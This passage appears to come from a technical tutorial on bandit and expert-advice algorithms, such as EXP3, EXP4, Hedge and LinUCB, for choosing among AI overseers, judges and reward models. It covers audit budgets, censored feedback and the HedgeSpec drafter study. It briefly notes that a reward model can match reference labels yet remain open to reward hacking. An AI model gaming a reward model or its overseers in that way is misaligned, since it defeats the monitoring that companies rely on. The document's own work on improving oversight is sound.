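where L̂(a) is its estimated total loss, η is 2/√t in round t, and x is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose that after 10,000 rounds one overseer has a clear lead and another is 2,000 points behind it, which corresponds to an error rate 20 percentage points higher. Tsallis-INF still follows the weaker overseer about once in 440 rounds, and EXP3 about once in 1.8 million. The extra trials keep the estimates for weak overseers from becoming so noisy.

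The regret of Tsallis-INF is at most 4√(KT) + 1. This bound has the best possible order, but in the running example it is 1,132, about twice EXP3's bound. A version of EXP3 that also works without knowing T has a bound of 2√(KT ln K), or 816 in the example, and the bound for Tsallis-INF is lower than this only for panels of 55 or more. Zimmert and Seldin reduce the leading constant from 4 to 2 by using less noisy loss estimates, but this adds a term of 10K ln T, so it helps only in long runs. For a panel of eight, the worst-case bound is little reason to choose Tsallis-INF. The case for it is stronger when losses are random.

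### Bad luck in a single run

The bound of 577 is on regret averaged over the learner's random draws, but a company has only one run. Under Hedge the difference is modest, since regret is at most 224 in 95% of runs. EXP3 has no comparable guarantee, because its weights depend on noisy estimates, and one unlucky draw can affect thousands of later rounds.

Suppose overseer B started badly, so that its probability fell to 0.001, but has since become the best on the panel. If the learner draws B on one of its rare errors, the estimated loss is 1,000, and B's weight falls to less than a thousandth of what it was. To offset this error, the estimated losses of the overseers that the learner follows instead have to rise by another 1,000. If those overseers err on 20% of the answers, that takes about 5,000 more rounds, or half of the run. If B errs on only 5%, the delay causes about 750 extra errors.

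Choosing an overseer at random some of the time, as Auer and colleagues originally did, keeps every overseer's probability above a minimum but does not solve the problem. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi point out that the share of random choices can't be much above 1/√T without adding to the regret, and that at that share the variance of an overseer's estimated total loss can still be of order T^1.5. For T = 10,000, this means a standard deviation of order 1,000.

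EXP3.P, also by Auer and colleagues, makes two changes. It chooses an overseer at random in a fixed share of rounds, about 4.3% in the running example, and it adds a bonus to every overseer's estimated reward. The bonus is larger for overseers with a lower probability of being chosen, which makes the estimates unlikely to undervalue a good overseer that the learner rarely follows. But the random choices continue to the end of the run, even if it has long been clear which overseers are poor.

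*Explore no more* (Neu, 2015) shows that the random choices are unnecessary. Its method, EXP3-IX, divides the observed loss by p + γ instead of p, where γ is half the learning rate, or 0.0036 in the running example. This hardly changes the estimate for an overseer with a probability of one half, but in the example with B it reduces the estimate from 1,000 to 217 and the delay from 5,000 rounds to about 1,100. The loss estimates are now slightly too low on average, particularly for overseers that the learner rarely follows, so these overseers tend to get more weight than unbiased estimates would give them.

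In the running example, regret in 95% of runs is at most 2,181 for EXP3-IX and 2,688 for EXP3.P, both about ten times the 224 for Hedge. A guarantee of at most 2,181 extra errors in 10,000 answers has little practical use, so the case for EXP3-IX depends more on how it performs in experiments.

Neu tested the three bandit methods on a simulated problem with ten options and a million rounds. Eight options had an average loss of 0.5 throughout, and the ninth had 0.4. The tenth had 0.6 in the first half and 0.1 in the second, so its total loss fell below the ninth's after about five sixths of the run. An overseer that improves after an update would produce a similar pattern. Over 50 runs and a wide range of learning rates, EXP3-IX had much lower regret than EXP3.P and handled the change halfway through much more reliably than EXP3. Neu also noticed that in several experiments EXP3-IX tried every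 option roughly √T times in T rounds, although nothing in the method requires it.

### When losses are random

If the items are similar and each overseer has a fixed error rate, the simplest plan is to try every overseer for a while and then keep the best. Seldin calculates how long this trial should last for two overseers whose error rates differ by a gap Δ. With Δ = 0.1 and T = 10,000, the trial should last about 1,840 rounds, and the pseudo-regret is at most 112. But the learner must know the gap in advance, and with more than two overseers, the smallest gap determines the length of the trial for all of them.

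UCB methods avoid both problems by following the overseer that could plausibly be the best. UCB stands for upper confidence bound, since the original versions work with rewards. With losses, the learner uses the lower end of the confidence interval. In Seldin's version of UCB1, it follows the overseer with the lowest value of

average observed loss − √(3 ln t / (2N))

where N is the number of times it has followed that overseer. Suppose that after 40 rounds, A has made 3 errors in 30 trials and B has made 2 in 10. The values are 0.10 − 0.43 = −0.33 for A and 0.20 − 0.75 = −0.55 for B. The learner follows B, despite its worse record, because ten trials say so little.

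Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, randomizes the choice instead. The learner keeps a probability distribution for each overseer's error rate, draws one value from each distribution, and follows the overseer with the lowest draw. If the learner starts by treating all error rates as equally likely, an overseer's distribution after e errors in n trials is a beta distribution with parameters e + 1 and n − e + 1. With the records above, B has about a 17% chance of the lower draw, so the learner mostly follows A but keeps testing B.

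Both methods have a pseudo-regret of order ln T / Δ for each inferior overseer, where Δ is the difference between its error rate and the best one. UCB1 needs about 6 ln T / Δ² trials of an inferior overseer before the confidence interval is narrow enough to rule it out, and each trial adds Δ to the pseudo-regret. Seldin's bound for the whole panel is slightly more than 6 Σ ln T / Δ. This grows very slowly with T, but the constant is large. With seven inferior overseers and a gap of 0.1 for each, the bound is about 3,870 at 10,000 rounds, although no learner's pseudo-regret could exceed 1,000 by then. The bound falls below EXP3's only after about a million rounds.

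A 1985 lower bound by Lai and Robbins gives a better estimate of the loss. In a long run, any method that does well on all panels must try each inferior overseer about ln T / kl times. Here kl is the relative entropy between that overseer's error rate and the best one's, which measures how quickly trials can distinguish the two. If the best overseer errs on 5% of answers and the other seven on 15%, the bound gives about 131 trials of each inferior overseer and 92 extra errors in total. If the error rates are 45% and 55%, it gives 459 trials of each and 321 extra errors. These numbers are rough because the bound is exact only in the limit of very long runs. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi describe a refinement, KL-UCB, whose bound has essentially the same leading term, so regret of this size is achievable in long runs.

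With full information, by contrast, the bound for Hedge with a falling learning rate does not grow with T on this kind of panel. In one of Seldin's exercises, the learner sees only one loss per round, rather than all eight, but can choose whose loss to see independently of which overseer it follows. Its regret need not grow with T either. Under bandit feedback, the learner can test a doubtful overseer only by following it, and it must keep doing so occasionally for as long as the run lasts. A company that obtains a reference label anyway can avoid this by running one additional overseer on the same answer.

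UCB and Thompson sampling also rely much more than EXP3 on the assumption that losses are random. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi note that UCB's regret can grow in proportion to T on certain fixed sequences. Zimmert and Seldin give examples in which both UCB1 and Thompson sampling have almost linear regret, including one in which the general level of losses changes but the gaps between the options do not. Something similar could happen to a company whose chatbot gets harder questions in some weeks than in others. Suppose overseer A errs on 5% of answers in easy weeks and 35% in hard ones, while overseer B errs on 10% and 40%. A is always better, but B will have the better record if the learner followed A mostly in hard weeks and B mostly in easy ones.

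Tsallis-INF can be used without knowing in advance whether the gaps between overseers are stable. Its regret is of order ln T / Δ per inferior overseer if they are, and its worst-case bound holds even if they aren't. The proof of the logarithmic bound requires a single best overseer, but Zimmert and Seldin's experiments suggest that this condition is unnecessary. In their simulations with random losses averaging close to 0.5, Tsallis-INF did only slightly worse than Thompson sampling and much better than UCB1 and EXP3. This makes it a reasonable default when one doesn't know how stable the stream of items will be.

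### Using features of the item

All these methods look for the one overseer that is best overall. The simplest way to route different kinds of item to different overseers is to run a separate copy of EXP3 for each kind. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi show that with S kinds, the regret relative to the best overseer for each kind is at most √(2 T S K ln K). With four kinds the bound doubles to 1,154, because each copy learns only from its own share of the rounds. EXP4, a relative of EXP3, bounds the regret relative to the best rule in any given list of rules for assigning overseers to items.

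LinUCB, which Li and colleagues introduced in 2010 for recommending news articles, lets the learner apply what it learns from one item to similar ones. It describes each item by a list x of d numbers, such as its length and whether it contains code. It assumes that each overseer a has an expected loss of θₐ·x, a linear function of these features with unknown coefficients θₐ. Each round has three steps.

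1. For each overseer, estimate θₐ by regularized least squares from the rounds in which the learner followed that overseer.
2. Compute √(xᵀ Mₐ⁻¹ x), where Mₐ is the sum of xxᵀ over those rounds plus a multiple of the identity matrix. This is large if the overseer has had few items like x.
3. Follow the overseer with the lowest value of θₐ·x − α√(xᵀ Mₐ⁻¹ x), where α controls how much the learner explores.

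With only two indicator features, one for mathematics and one for essays, the method is close to running UCB separately on each kind of item. For an overseer with a record of 100 mathematics items and 4 essays, the term after the minus sign is about 0.10α on mathematics and 0.45α on essays, since the identity matrix adds one to each count. The learner therefore explores this overseer much more readily on essays than on mathematics.

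The guarantee depends on the linear assumption and on the noise. The lecture notes *bandit theory part ii* (2016) analyse this kind of method for independent noise that averages zero and is sub-Gaussian, meaning that its extreme values are no more likely than under some normal distribution. Losses between 0 and 1 always satisfy the sub-Gaussian condition, but linearity is more doubtful. If an overseer is reliable on short and long answers but poor on those in between, a linear function of length can't describe its performance, and the learner could keep misjudging it however much data it collects. Adding the square of the length as a feature would fix this particular problem, but only if the designer anticipates it.

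Contextual Thompson sampling usually makes the same linear assumption and adds a prior for the coefficients and a noise model, both usually normal. The learner draws coefficients for each overseer from a normal distribution centred on the current estimate, with a spread proportional to Mₐ⁻¹, and follows the overseer with the lowest predicted loss. This random draw replaces subtracting a margin. *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions Between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (Chen, Lv and Xie, 2026) also describes neural bandits, which replace the linear function with a neural network. Nguyen and colleagues used LinUCB to choose among reward models.

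## When is choosing among overseers really a bandit problem?

In the running example, the regret bound is 102 if the learner scores all eight overseers in every round and 577 if it scores only the one it followed. Before accepting the larger bound, a company should check whether it can compute the other seven losses, which are often missing only because nobody did. Three questions, asked in this order, are usually enough to tell.

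1. Does the loss depend only on a verdict and a reference label, and would the label have been the same whichever overseer the learner followed? If so, the company can run the other overseers on the stored item and score them against the same label. The problem has full information.
2. Does an outcome appear only for the decision that the company took, such as the answer it released? Then this is a bandit problem over decisions. Overseers that recommended the same decision share its loss, so the number of decisions matters more than the number of overseers.
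3. Is the loss a consequence of acting on one particular overseer, such as how well a model performs after training on that overseer's scores? Then the company cannot compute any other overseer's loss, and this is a true bandit problem over overseers.

### Scoring the others on a stored item

Screening finished answers usually gives full information, because the company still has the text after an audit. It can run the other seven overseers straight away or overnight in a batch, as long as the losses arrive before the learner needs the new weights.

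The label must not depend on which overseer the learner followed, but it can in ways that are easy to miss. An auditor who sees that overseer's verdict and explanation may be swayed by them, and the label then favours that overseer over the other seven. Hiding both from the auditor prevents this. If the company audits only the answers it released, the blocked ones never get a label, a problem discussed in the next section. If the chatbot learns from the verdicts, later items will also depend on which overseer the learner followed.

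*Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback* (Wei, Pal and colleagues, 2026) also relies on stored items. Its learner sends each prompt to one of K language models and can get only m evaluations, from people or from a stronger model acting as a judge. At regular intervals, it chooses from all the earlier prompts the one whose evaluation would add most to what it has learned about the models from previous evaluations. If prompts have d features, the regret is at most of order dT/√m when each evaluation covers all K models, and dT√(K/m) when it covers only the model that answered. With eight models, the second bound is 2.8 times the first.

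This difference depends partly on how the budget is counted. Evaluating all eight models on one prompt requires grading eight different answers, and if each graded answer uses one unit of the budget, the two bounds have the same order. With overseers the difference remains, because they all judge the same answer and one label scores all eight verdicts.

### When only the decision taken has an outcome

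Suppose the company has no auditors and measures loss by how users react, from 0 for a satisfied user to 1 for a serious complaint. It sees how the user reacts to the answer if it releases it, or to the refusal if it blocks it, but never both. But following any overseer that recommended the decision taken would have led to the same reaction, so the company can use one outcome to score several overseers.

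With right-or-wrong losses and only two decisions, the company would have full information, because learning that approval was wrong reveals that rejection was right. With more than two options, learning that a choice was wrong generally doesn't reveal which one was right. Suppose the overseers sort answers into five policy categories, and the company hears only whether its own choice was correct. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi call this the bandit multiclass problem. The company can score all eight overseers when its choice is correct, since every other category must be wrong, but otherwise it can score only those that chose the same category as it did.

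EXP4, which Auer and colleagues introduced along with EXP3, is the standard method for bandit problems over decisions. When each overseer recommends a single decision, a round runs as follows.

1. Collect a recommendation from every overseer.
2. Give each decision a probability equal to the total weight of the overseers that recommend it, and draw one decision.
3. Observe the loss of that decision and divide it by the decision's probability.
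4. Charge the result to every overseer that recommended the decision and zero to the others. Then update the weights as in Hedge.

An overseer can also split its recommendation among the options, say 70% for approval and 30% for rejection. If the system then approves, EXP4 assigns that overseer 70% of the estimated loss from approval.

Suppose the three overseers from the first section have weights of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25, and the first approves an answer while the other two reject it. The learner then rejects the answer with probability 0.55. If it does so and the user is mildly annoyed, for a loss of 0.4, EXP4 estimates a loss of 0.4/0.55 = 0.73 for each of the two overseers that recommended rejection. If EXP3 had followed the third overseer, it would have estimated a loss of 0.4/0.25 = 1.6 for that overseer and zero for the second, although both gave the same advice. EXP4's estimates are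 less noisy because they pool the weights of overseers that agree.

The proof of the regret bound differs from the one for EXP3 in a single step. In EXP3, the squared estimates add at most 1 per overseer in each round. In EXP4, overseers that recommend the same decision have the same estimate, at most 1/P, where P is both their combined weight and the probability of drawing that decision. On average, their weighted squared estimates add up to at most P × P × 1/P² = 1. The total is therefore at most 1 per decision, however many overseers recommend it. With A decisions,

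expected regret ≤ ln K / η + η A T / 2

and the best learning rate, η = √(2 ln K / (AT)), gives a bound of √(2 T A ln K). Seldin states it in this form. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi's printed theorem has the numbers of experts and decisions the wrong way round, but their proof leads to the same result.

For approve or reject with eight overseers, η is 0.0144 and EXP4's bound is 288, half of EXP3's 577. The advantage grows with the number of overseers. With 80, the bounds are 419 for EXP4 and 2,648 for EXP3. With full information, the simpler proof for Hedge gives a bound of 204, so when there are only two decisions, not seeing the other outcome raises the bound by a factor of √2. EXP4 makes better use of scarce outcomes, but it needs a verdict from every overseer in every round, so it doesn't reduce the cost of running the panel.

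A better algorithm could improve on this only slightly for a small panel. Seldin reports matching upper and lower bounds of order √(AT ln(K/A)) for problems with more overseers than decisions. With K = 8 and A = 2, the logarithm falls from 2.08 to 1.39, which would reduce the bound by 18% if the constants were equal. *Improved Regret Bounds for Bandits with Expert Advice* (Cesa-Bianchi, Eldowa and colleagues, 2024) proves an explicit bound of this order, but its constant is larger, and the bound comes to 858 in the running example, three times the bound for EXP4.

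### Picking the best of several answers

In best-of-n sampling, a chatbot drafts n answers to the same prompt and the company releases the one that an overseer scores highest. The decisions are now the n drafts. Suppose there are 16 drafts and eight equally weighted overseers, A to H, whose favourites are as follows.

| Draft | Overseers that rank it first | Probability of release |
|---|---|---|
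| 3 | A, B, C | 3/8 |
| 7 | D, E | 2/8 |
| 9 | F | 1/8 |
| 12 | G | 1/8 |
| 15 | H | 1/8 |

If the learner releases draft 12 and an auditor finds it wrong, the company knows that G chose badly but learns nothing about draft 3, so it can't score A, B or C. If the learner had released draft 3 instead, the company could have scored all three from one audit. On average, auditing the released draft lets the company score two of the eight overseers here.

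With A = 16 the bound is 816, which is too pessimistic because the learner never releases a draft that no overseer ranks first. In the proof, only drafts with a positive probability count, so the average number of different favourites per round can replace A. With five different favourites, as in the table, the bound is 456, and with three it is 353. If all eight overseers always prefer different drafts, EXP4 is the same as EXP3 and the bound is again 577.

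Cesa-Bianchi, Eldowa and colleagues take this idea further with a regret bound that depends on how much the overseers disagree. When each overseer has one definite favourite, their measure of disagreement equals the number of different favourites minus one. It is zero when all the overseers agree, because the choice among them then cannot add to the regret. But the leading constant in the bound is about 103, which makes the bound larger than the total number of rounds in this example. The result is therefore useful for understanding how regret depends on disagreement, but less useful for planning.

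The company could recover full information by auditing all five favourites, which would take five times as many labels. If the reference label is itself an answer, such as the correct result of a mathematics problem, a program may instead be able to check all 16 drafts against it with almost no extra effort.

A third way is to change the loss. Reward models score every draft, so the company can compare the label of one audited draft with all eight scores for that draft. This measures how accurately an overseer scores the drafts the company releases, not how good its own top picks are. An overseer could score 15 of 16 drafts accurately and so do well on this measure, but still pick the wrong draft every time because it badly overrates the last one, a fluent wrong answer.

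### HedgeSpec: one text that scores every draft model

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Not-a-Bandit* that full-information feedback is available in a problem earlier researchers had treated as a bandit. Their system, HedgeSpec, selects draft models rather than overseers, and it does not judge whether an answer is good or safe. But its choice has the same structure, and they directly compare full-information and bandit feedback in experiments.

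A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token normally takes a full pass through the model. Speculative decoding speeds this up by adding a much smaller model, the drafter. The drafter proposes the next few tokens, and the large model, the target, checks them in a single pass. The target accepts tokens up to the first rejection and supplies the next one itself. The acceptance rule ensures that the final text has the same probability distribution as if the target had written it alone, so the choice of drafter affects only the speed. A drafter tuned on Python code may get long runs of code accepted but do poorly on medical questions, so a company might keep several drafters and learn which to use.

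MetaSD (2024) and BanditSpec (2025) treated the choice among drafters as a bandit problem. In the version of MetaSD described in *Multi-Drafter Speculative Decoding with Alignment Feedback* (2026), the learner tries each drafter once and then applies a UCB rule, updating its estimate only for the drafter it just used. This seems natural, because a drafter that proposed nothing had nothing accepted or rejected. *When Drafts Evolve* (2026) likewise treats the target model's acceptances and rejections as a ready-made reward for bandit algorithms.

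Liu and colleagues noticed that the verified text is enough to score every drafter. The learner feeds this text to the drafters it did not use and compares their predictions with the probabilities the target has already computed. The text follows the target's distribution whichever drafter was used, so it serves the same purpose as a reference label that doesn't depend on which overseer the learner followed.

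#### The one-step counterfactual estimator

We want to estimate how many tokens a drafter would have gained in one pass of the target. For each position k, let γₖ be the probability that the target would accept the drafter's token, given the text before it. Under the standard acceptance rule, γₖ is the sum, over all possible tokens, of the smaller of the two models' probabilities. If the target gives "the" a probability of 0.6 and "a" 0.4, and the drafter gives them 0.9 and 0.1, then γₖ is 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7.

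For drafts of up to D tokens, the estimated number gained is

Σₖ k × (1 − γₖ) × γ₁ × … × γₖ₋₁

where k runs from 1 to D + 1 and the last γ is set to zero. Each term is k times the estimated probability that the first rejection comes at position k, or that the draft ends there. The count includes the token that the target supplies itself. The sum simplifies to 1 + γ₁ + γ₁γ₂ + … + γ₁γ₂…γ_D. With D = 2 and acceptance probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, it is 1 + 0.8 + 0.4 = 2.2 tokens.

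Liu and colleagues prove that this estimate is right on average. The drafter might have proposed different tokens from those in the text, and the target might then have continued differently, so an exact calculation would have to cover every possible continuation. The estimator avoids this because γₖ is the probability of accepting any token at position k, not only the one in the text, and because the text is a fair sample of what the target would write. The variance of the estimate is at most D²/4 for any number of drafters, while the corresponding bound for the EXP3 version of BanditSpec grows in proportion to the number of drafters.

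#### Censoring and its repair

The estimator needs the next D tokens of the text, but the current pass may have produced fewer, a problem Liu and colleagues call censoring. If the second token from the drafter in use is rejected, the verified text stops there, and the learner can't yet determine how much further another drafter would have got.

Ignoring it can leave the learner stuck with the worse drafter. In an example based on theirs, the target always accepts the first drafter's first token and never its second, so each pass gains exactly two tokens. The second drafter has acceptance probabilities of 0.4 at the first two positions and 0.9 after that, so with drafts of up to seven tokens it would gain an average of 2.15 per pass. But while the learner uses the first drafter, it observes only two positions at a time, so it estimates the second drafter's gain as 1 + 0.4 + 0.16 = 1.56 and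 never switches.

The learner can fix this by waiting while the target continues writing. After another pass or two, it has all D tokens and can compute the full estimate for the earlier position. This turns censoring into delayed feedback, with a delay of at most 2D tokens. In the worst case, the regret bound is multiplied by roughly the square root of the delay. If losses are random and independent, the delay adds at most its own length to the bound, or 14 for D = 7. Text is not a series of independent draws, so Liu and colleagues use the simple queue behind this second result as a heuristic. They also report that censoring did little harm with their actual drafters, and that updating after each pass without waiting worked as well.

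This problem can be harder when overseers watch an agent carry out a long task. If the learner follows an overseer that halts the run at step 5, it will not find out whether another overseer would have caught a mistake at step 9. Waiting doesn't help, because the run has ended. To find out, the company would have to let the run continue in an isolated test environment.

#### What full information gained

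Liu and colleagues tuned seven drafters, each on its own subject, and compared HedgeSpec with two bandit methods from BanditSpec and with EAGLE-3, the general-purpose drafter from which they had made the specialists. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the target, the averages over seven subjects were:

| Method | Mean accepted tokens | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| HedgeSpec | 7.15 | 90.4 |
| EAGLE-3 alone | 5.69 | 74.3 |
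| UCBSpec (bandit) | 5.09 | 68.9 |
| EXP3Spec (bandit) | 4.86 | 65.2 |

Always using the right specialist for the subject would have given 7.43, so HedgeSpec came within 4% of the best choice. The bandit methods did worse than using the general drafter without learning, because they used too much of each answer to try out unsuitable specialists. Qwen-3-8B writes longer answers, which give the learner more rounds. With that model, both bandit methods beat the general drafter (4.58 and 4.37 against 4.23), but HedgeSpec reached 6.37. The bandit methods also got worse as Liu and colleagues added drafters to the pool, while HedgeSpec was almost unaffected, as the regret bounds suggest.

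Feedback doesn't explain all of the difference. HedgeSpec's main results use NormalHedge. With ordinary Hedge, its average on Llama falls from 7.15 to 6.20, which leaves a little over half of its advantage over UCBSpec's 5.09. Liu and colleagues think that Hedge moved its weights too cautiously and that better tuning would help.

The extra evaluations took little compute. Running one drafter over the verified text took 2.5 milliseconds, compared with 75.7 for one pass of the target, and updating the weights took 0.4. Running the other six drafters one after another would take about 15 milliseconds, a fifth of the time for a target pass, and running them in parallel would take less. The extra work did slow HedgeSpec, whose advantage over UCBSpec is 40% in accepted tokens but 31% in speed. An AI judge can be as large as the model it oversees, so a company can't assume that running seven more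 of them will take so little compute.

Liu and colleagues also trained a classifier to choose the drafter from the prompt alone. It was right on every test prompt, but when they added an instruction to write two answers and output the better one, it sent 90% of the mathematics questions and 98% of the medical ones to the wrong drafter. On the medical questions with Llama, accepted tokens averaged 3.03 with the classifier and 5.56 with HedgeSpec, which could correct its choice partway through an answer. A fixed rule for assigning overseers to items could fail the same way when the style of the prompts changes.

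### Losses that come from acting on the overseer

Sometimes the losses of the overseers that weren't chosen can't be computed from stored items or text. When Nguyen and colleagues choose a reward model for a batch of prompts, they measure success by the language model's training loss on the preferences that reward model produced, which they know only after the training step. To find out what another reward model would have achieved, they would have to repeat the training step with that model.

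Problems of this kind also tend to have few rounds. Suppose the company selects one of eight reward models each week, trains its chatbot with it, and measures user satisfaction at the end of the week. After a year, the bound for EXP3 is 42 out of a maximum possible loss of 52, which guarantees almost nothing. With full information, Hedge's bound would be 7.4. The company could get full information by training eight copies of the chatbot from the same starting point each week, one per reward model, and testing them all on comparable users, which may be affordable for a small model.

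A cheaper alternative is to replace the loss with one that the company can compute for every overseer, such as how often each reward model agrees with reference labels on stored answers. One label is then enough to score all eight. But a reward model can agree with the labels and still be open to reward hacking, so the company has to decide whether a precise measure of this substitute is worth more than a very noisy measure of what it cares about. With 52 rounds a year, the substitute is probably better for ruling out poor reward models, and the company can then compare the rest in a few full training runs.

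### Human overseers

A human reviewer who didn't read an item could usually still read it, so the company could in principle get full information, but that would take 80,000 readings instead of 10,000.

If each answer gets a reference label, a useful middle course is for the learner to follow one reviewer and also give the answer to a second, drawn at random from the other seven. The learner then divides each reviewer's observed loss by the probability that that reviewer read the answer. Under EXP3, a reviewer followed with probability 0.02 has an estimated loss of up to 50. The random second reading raises that reviewer's chance of reading an answer to 16%, which limits the estimate to 6.25. In the proof for EXP3, this change replaces K with K/2, so the regret bound for 20,000 readings falls from 577 to 408. With four readers per answer, it is 288. The gain can be larger when losses are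 random, because regret then need not grow with T, though Seldin notes that the effect is more complicated when losses are adversarial.

Reviewers are also sometimes unavailable because of holidays or shifts. *Near-optimal Per-Action Regret Bounds for Sleeping Bandits* (2024) extends EXP4 to experts who are available only in some rounds, with a bound of the same order, √(TA ln K). The bound compares the learner's record with a reviewer's only over the rounds in which that reviewer was available. A part-time reviewer therefore doesn't lose weight for being away, but the learner takes longer to find out how good that reviewer is.

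A second reading also differs slightly from a first. Reviewers who have heard about the outcome can't judge the answer afresh, and those who know the decision has already been made may take less care. Mixing stored answers with new ones, without saying which is which, reduces both problems. It doesn't help when the reviewer does more than give a verdict. A reviewer who contacts the user, asks for details and rewrites the answer changes what happens next, and another reviewer can't repeat that conversation from the stored text.

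## What if correct answers are scarce, late or noisy?

Hedge's bound of 102 in the running example assumes 10,000 correct labels, each available before the next round. A company that pays for audits will have far fewer, and some will be late or wrong. Scarce and late labels slow the learner down, but it still moves towards the best overseer. Consistently biased labels do more harm, because they can lead the learner to the wrong overseer, and collecting more of them doesn't help.

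### Scoring the whole panel with each audit

Suppose the company audits each answer with probability p, independently of everything else. After an audit, the learner scores all eight overseers against the label, divides each loss by p, and updates the weights as in Hedge. Without an audit, it leaves the weights alone. *Minimizing regret with label-efficient prediction* (Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz, 2005) establishes the best possible regret for a fixed number of labels, up to a constant factor.

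Dividing by p is importance weighting again. *Prediction Learning and Games*, a textbook by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, bounds the regret with nearly the same proof as for EXP3. The squared estimates now average at most 1/p in each round, where EXP3 had K, so

expected regret ≤ ln K / η + η T / (2p)

The best learning rate is η = √(2p ln K / T), which gives a bound of √(2 T ln K / p). With p = 0.05, or about 500 audits, the bound is 912, and each error an audit uncovers reduces the overseer's weight by about 9%.

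If the company instead uses each audit to score only the overseer it followed, the learner must divide the observed loss by p and by the probability of following that overseer. The average of the squared estimates can then be as large as K/p, and the bound grows by a factor of √8.

| Share audited (p) | Audits | Bound, all eight scored | Bound, only the followed overseer scored |
|---|---|---|---|
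| 100% | 10,000 | 204 | 577 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 645 | 1,824 |
| 5% | 500 | 912 | 2,580 |
| 1% | 100 | 2,039 | 5,768 |

The company would need 4,000 audits instead of 500 to get down to 912 if it scored only the followed overseer. Each audit should therefore score every overseer, unless a verdict costs nearly as much as a label. Scoring part of the panel falls in between. *Advice-Efficient Prediction with Expert Advice* (Seldin, Bartlett and Crammer, 2013) proves a regret of order √((K/M) T ln K) for a learner that asks M of the K overseers in each round.

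A tighter argument halves the bounds for scoring all eight. The weights change only after audits, so the method is Hedge run on the audited answers. Across 500 such answers, Hedge's expected regret is at most 22.8. The audits are a random sample and each audited answer represents 20, so the expected regret over all answers is at most 456.

Regret per answer depends on the number of audits, not the number of answers. With 500 audits, the tighter bound is 4.6 extra errors per hundred answers, whether the company screens 10,000 answers or a million. So it makes little sense to set the audit budget as a percentage of traffic, at least while the overseers and the items stay the same.

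The company has to choose randomly which answers to audit. If it audits every twentieth answer, and conversations happen to be 20 answers long, it may compare its overseers only on how well they judge the last answer in each conversation.

### Choosing which answers to audit

If all eight overseers gave the same verdict, they all have the same loss, so an audit can't change their relative weights. *Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts* (Castro, Hellström and van Erven, 2023) uses this to save labels on approve-or-reject decisions. If x is the weighted share of approvals, the learner audits with a probability of about 4x(1 − x) and divides the losses by that probability. In the running example, a small safety margin adds 1.4 percentage points. The learner always audits when the weight is evenly split, 37% of the time when it is split 90–10, and 5% of the time when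 it is split 99–1.

This method keeps Hedge's full bound of 102. In the worst case it audits nearly everything, but if one overseer is better than the others by a gap Δ in every round, the number of audits is roughly √T/Δ², ignoring logarithmic factors. A gap of 0.1 gives about 10,000 audits, so the bound on audits guarantees no saving in the running example. A gap of 0.28, like the one between Gemini 3.1 Pro and the weaker judges on JudgeBench, gives about 1,300. In simulations by Castro and colleagues, the method did about as well as a learner that had every label, while using far fewer labels.

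A company that follows this rule strictly will rarely audit answers on which the panel agrees, so it could miss an error that all eight overseers make. Such errors don't add to regret, but they still matter to the company's users, so the company should also audit some answers chosen purely at random to measure the panel's overall error rate.

Auditing answers before releasing them, rather than after, also helps, because the company can then follow the reference label and avoid its own errors on the audited answers. The more errors the best overseer makes, the more of them these audits correct, which offsets some of the regret on unaudited answers. *Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries* (2024) proves a regret bound of 2T² ln K / k² for k such audits, if k is large enough. With 2,000 audits this bound is 104, while the formula for auditing afterwards gives 456.

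With only a handful of labels, worst-case bounds are too loose to be much use, and experiments are a better guide. *Budgeted Online Active Learning with Expert Advice and Episodic Priors* tests budgets of two to ten labels per growing season on crop predictions. The method divides the season into as many equal parts as there are labels and uses one label in each part, waiting for a day when the weighted variance of the experts' predictions exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, it runs the experts on past seasons' weather, without any labels, to estimate how much they will disagree. After each label, it updates the experts' weights using Hedge with a learning rate of 1, and it predicts with their weighted average.

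For maize leaf growth, 14 equally weighted experts had a typical (root-mean-square) error of 2.83. Two evenly spaced labels reduced the error only to 2.80, but two well-chosen labels reduced it to 2.14, and ten evenly spaced labels reduced it to 2.06. The gains were much smaller on real measurements of how well grapevines withstand cold, where the average error was 1.58 without labels, 1.64 with two evenly spaced labels, and 1.51 with two labels chosen by the better of the two threshold rules.

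A company that stores its answers has an easier problem than a grower, who can't go back and measure the vines as they were on an earlier day. At the end of the day, the company can audit the answers on which its overseers disagreed most. But if it always picks the most disputed answers, its sample is no longer random and the regret bounds above don't apply, because an overseer that does well on disputed answers may still do poorly on the rest.

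### When only released answers get labels

The decision to release or block an answer often determines whether it gets a label. Users may complain about a bad answer that the company released, but nobody looks at the answers it blocked. Helmbold, Littlestone and Long called this problem apple tasting, since the only way to find out whether an apple is good is to taste it. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (Chase and Mehalel, 2024) gives spam filtering as an example, because users rarely see the legitimate messages that a filter threw away.

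A learner in this position can repeat a mistake indefinitely. Suppose overseer A blocks everything that overseer B blocks, plus another 10% of answers, all of them harmless. A starts with 60% of the weight, and the learner always follows the heavier overseer. The company therefore blocks every answer the two disagree on and gets no label for it. On all other answers the overseers have the same loss, so their visible records stay equal and the weights never change. After 10,000 rounds, the company has blocked 1,000 harmless answers.

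If reviewers check only flagged answers, the error goes the other way. An overseer that misses a particular kind of harm never loses weight for it, as long as it has enough weight to keep those answers from being flagged.

If the company instead draws an overseer at random according to the weights, it no longer blocks every disputed answer. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, it releases 40% of them, and each label counts against A. Regret then grows no faster than √T, even though blocked answers get no labels. Only differences between losses matter, so the learner can assign blocking a loss of 0 and releasing a loss of +1 if the answer was bad or −1 if it was good. Only the overseers that recommended release then have nonzero losses, and their combined weight equals the probability of release. The two cancel as in EXP4, apart from a small minimum probability of release that keeps the loss estimates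 from becoming too large. Chase and Mehalel cite a bound of this kind for randomized learners, k plus a term of order √(T ln K), where k is the number of errors the best overseer makes.

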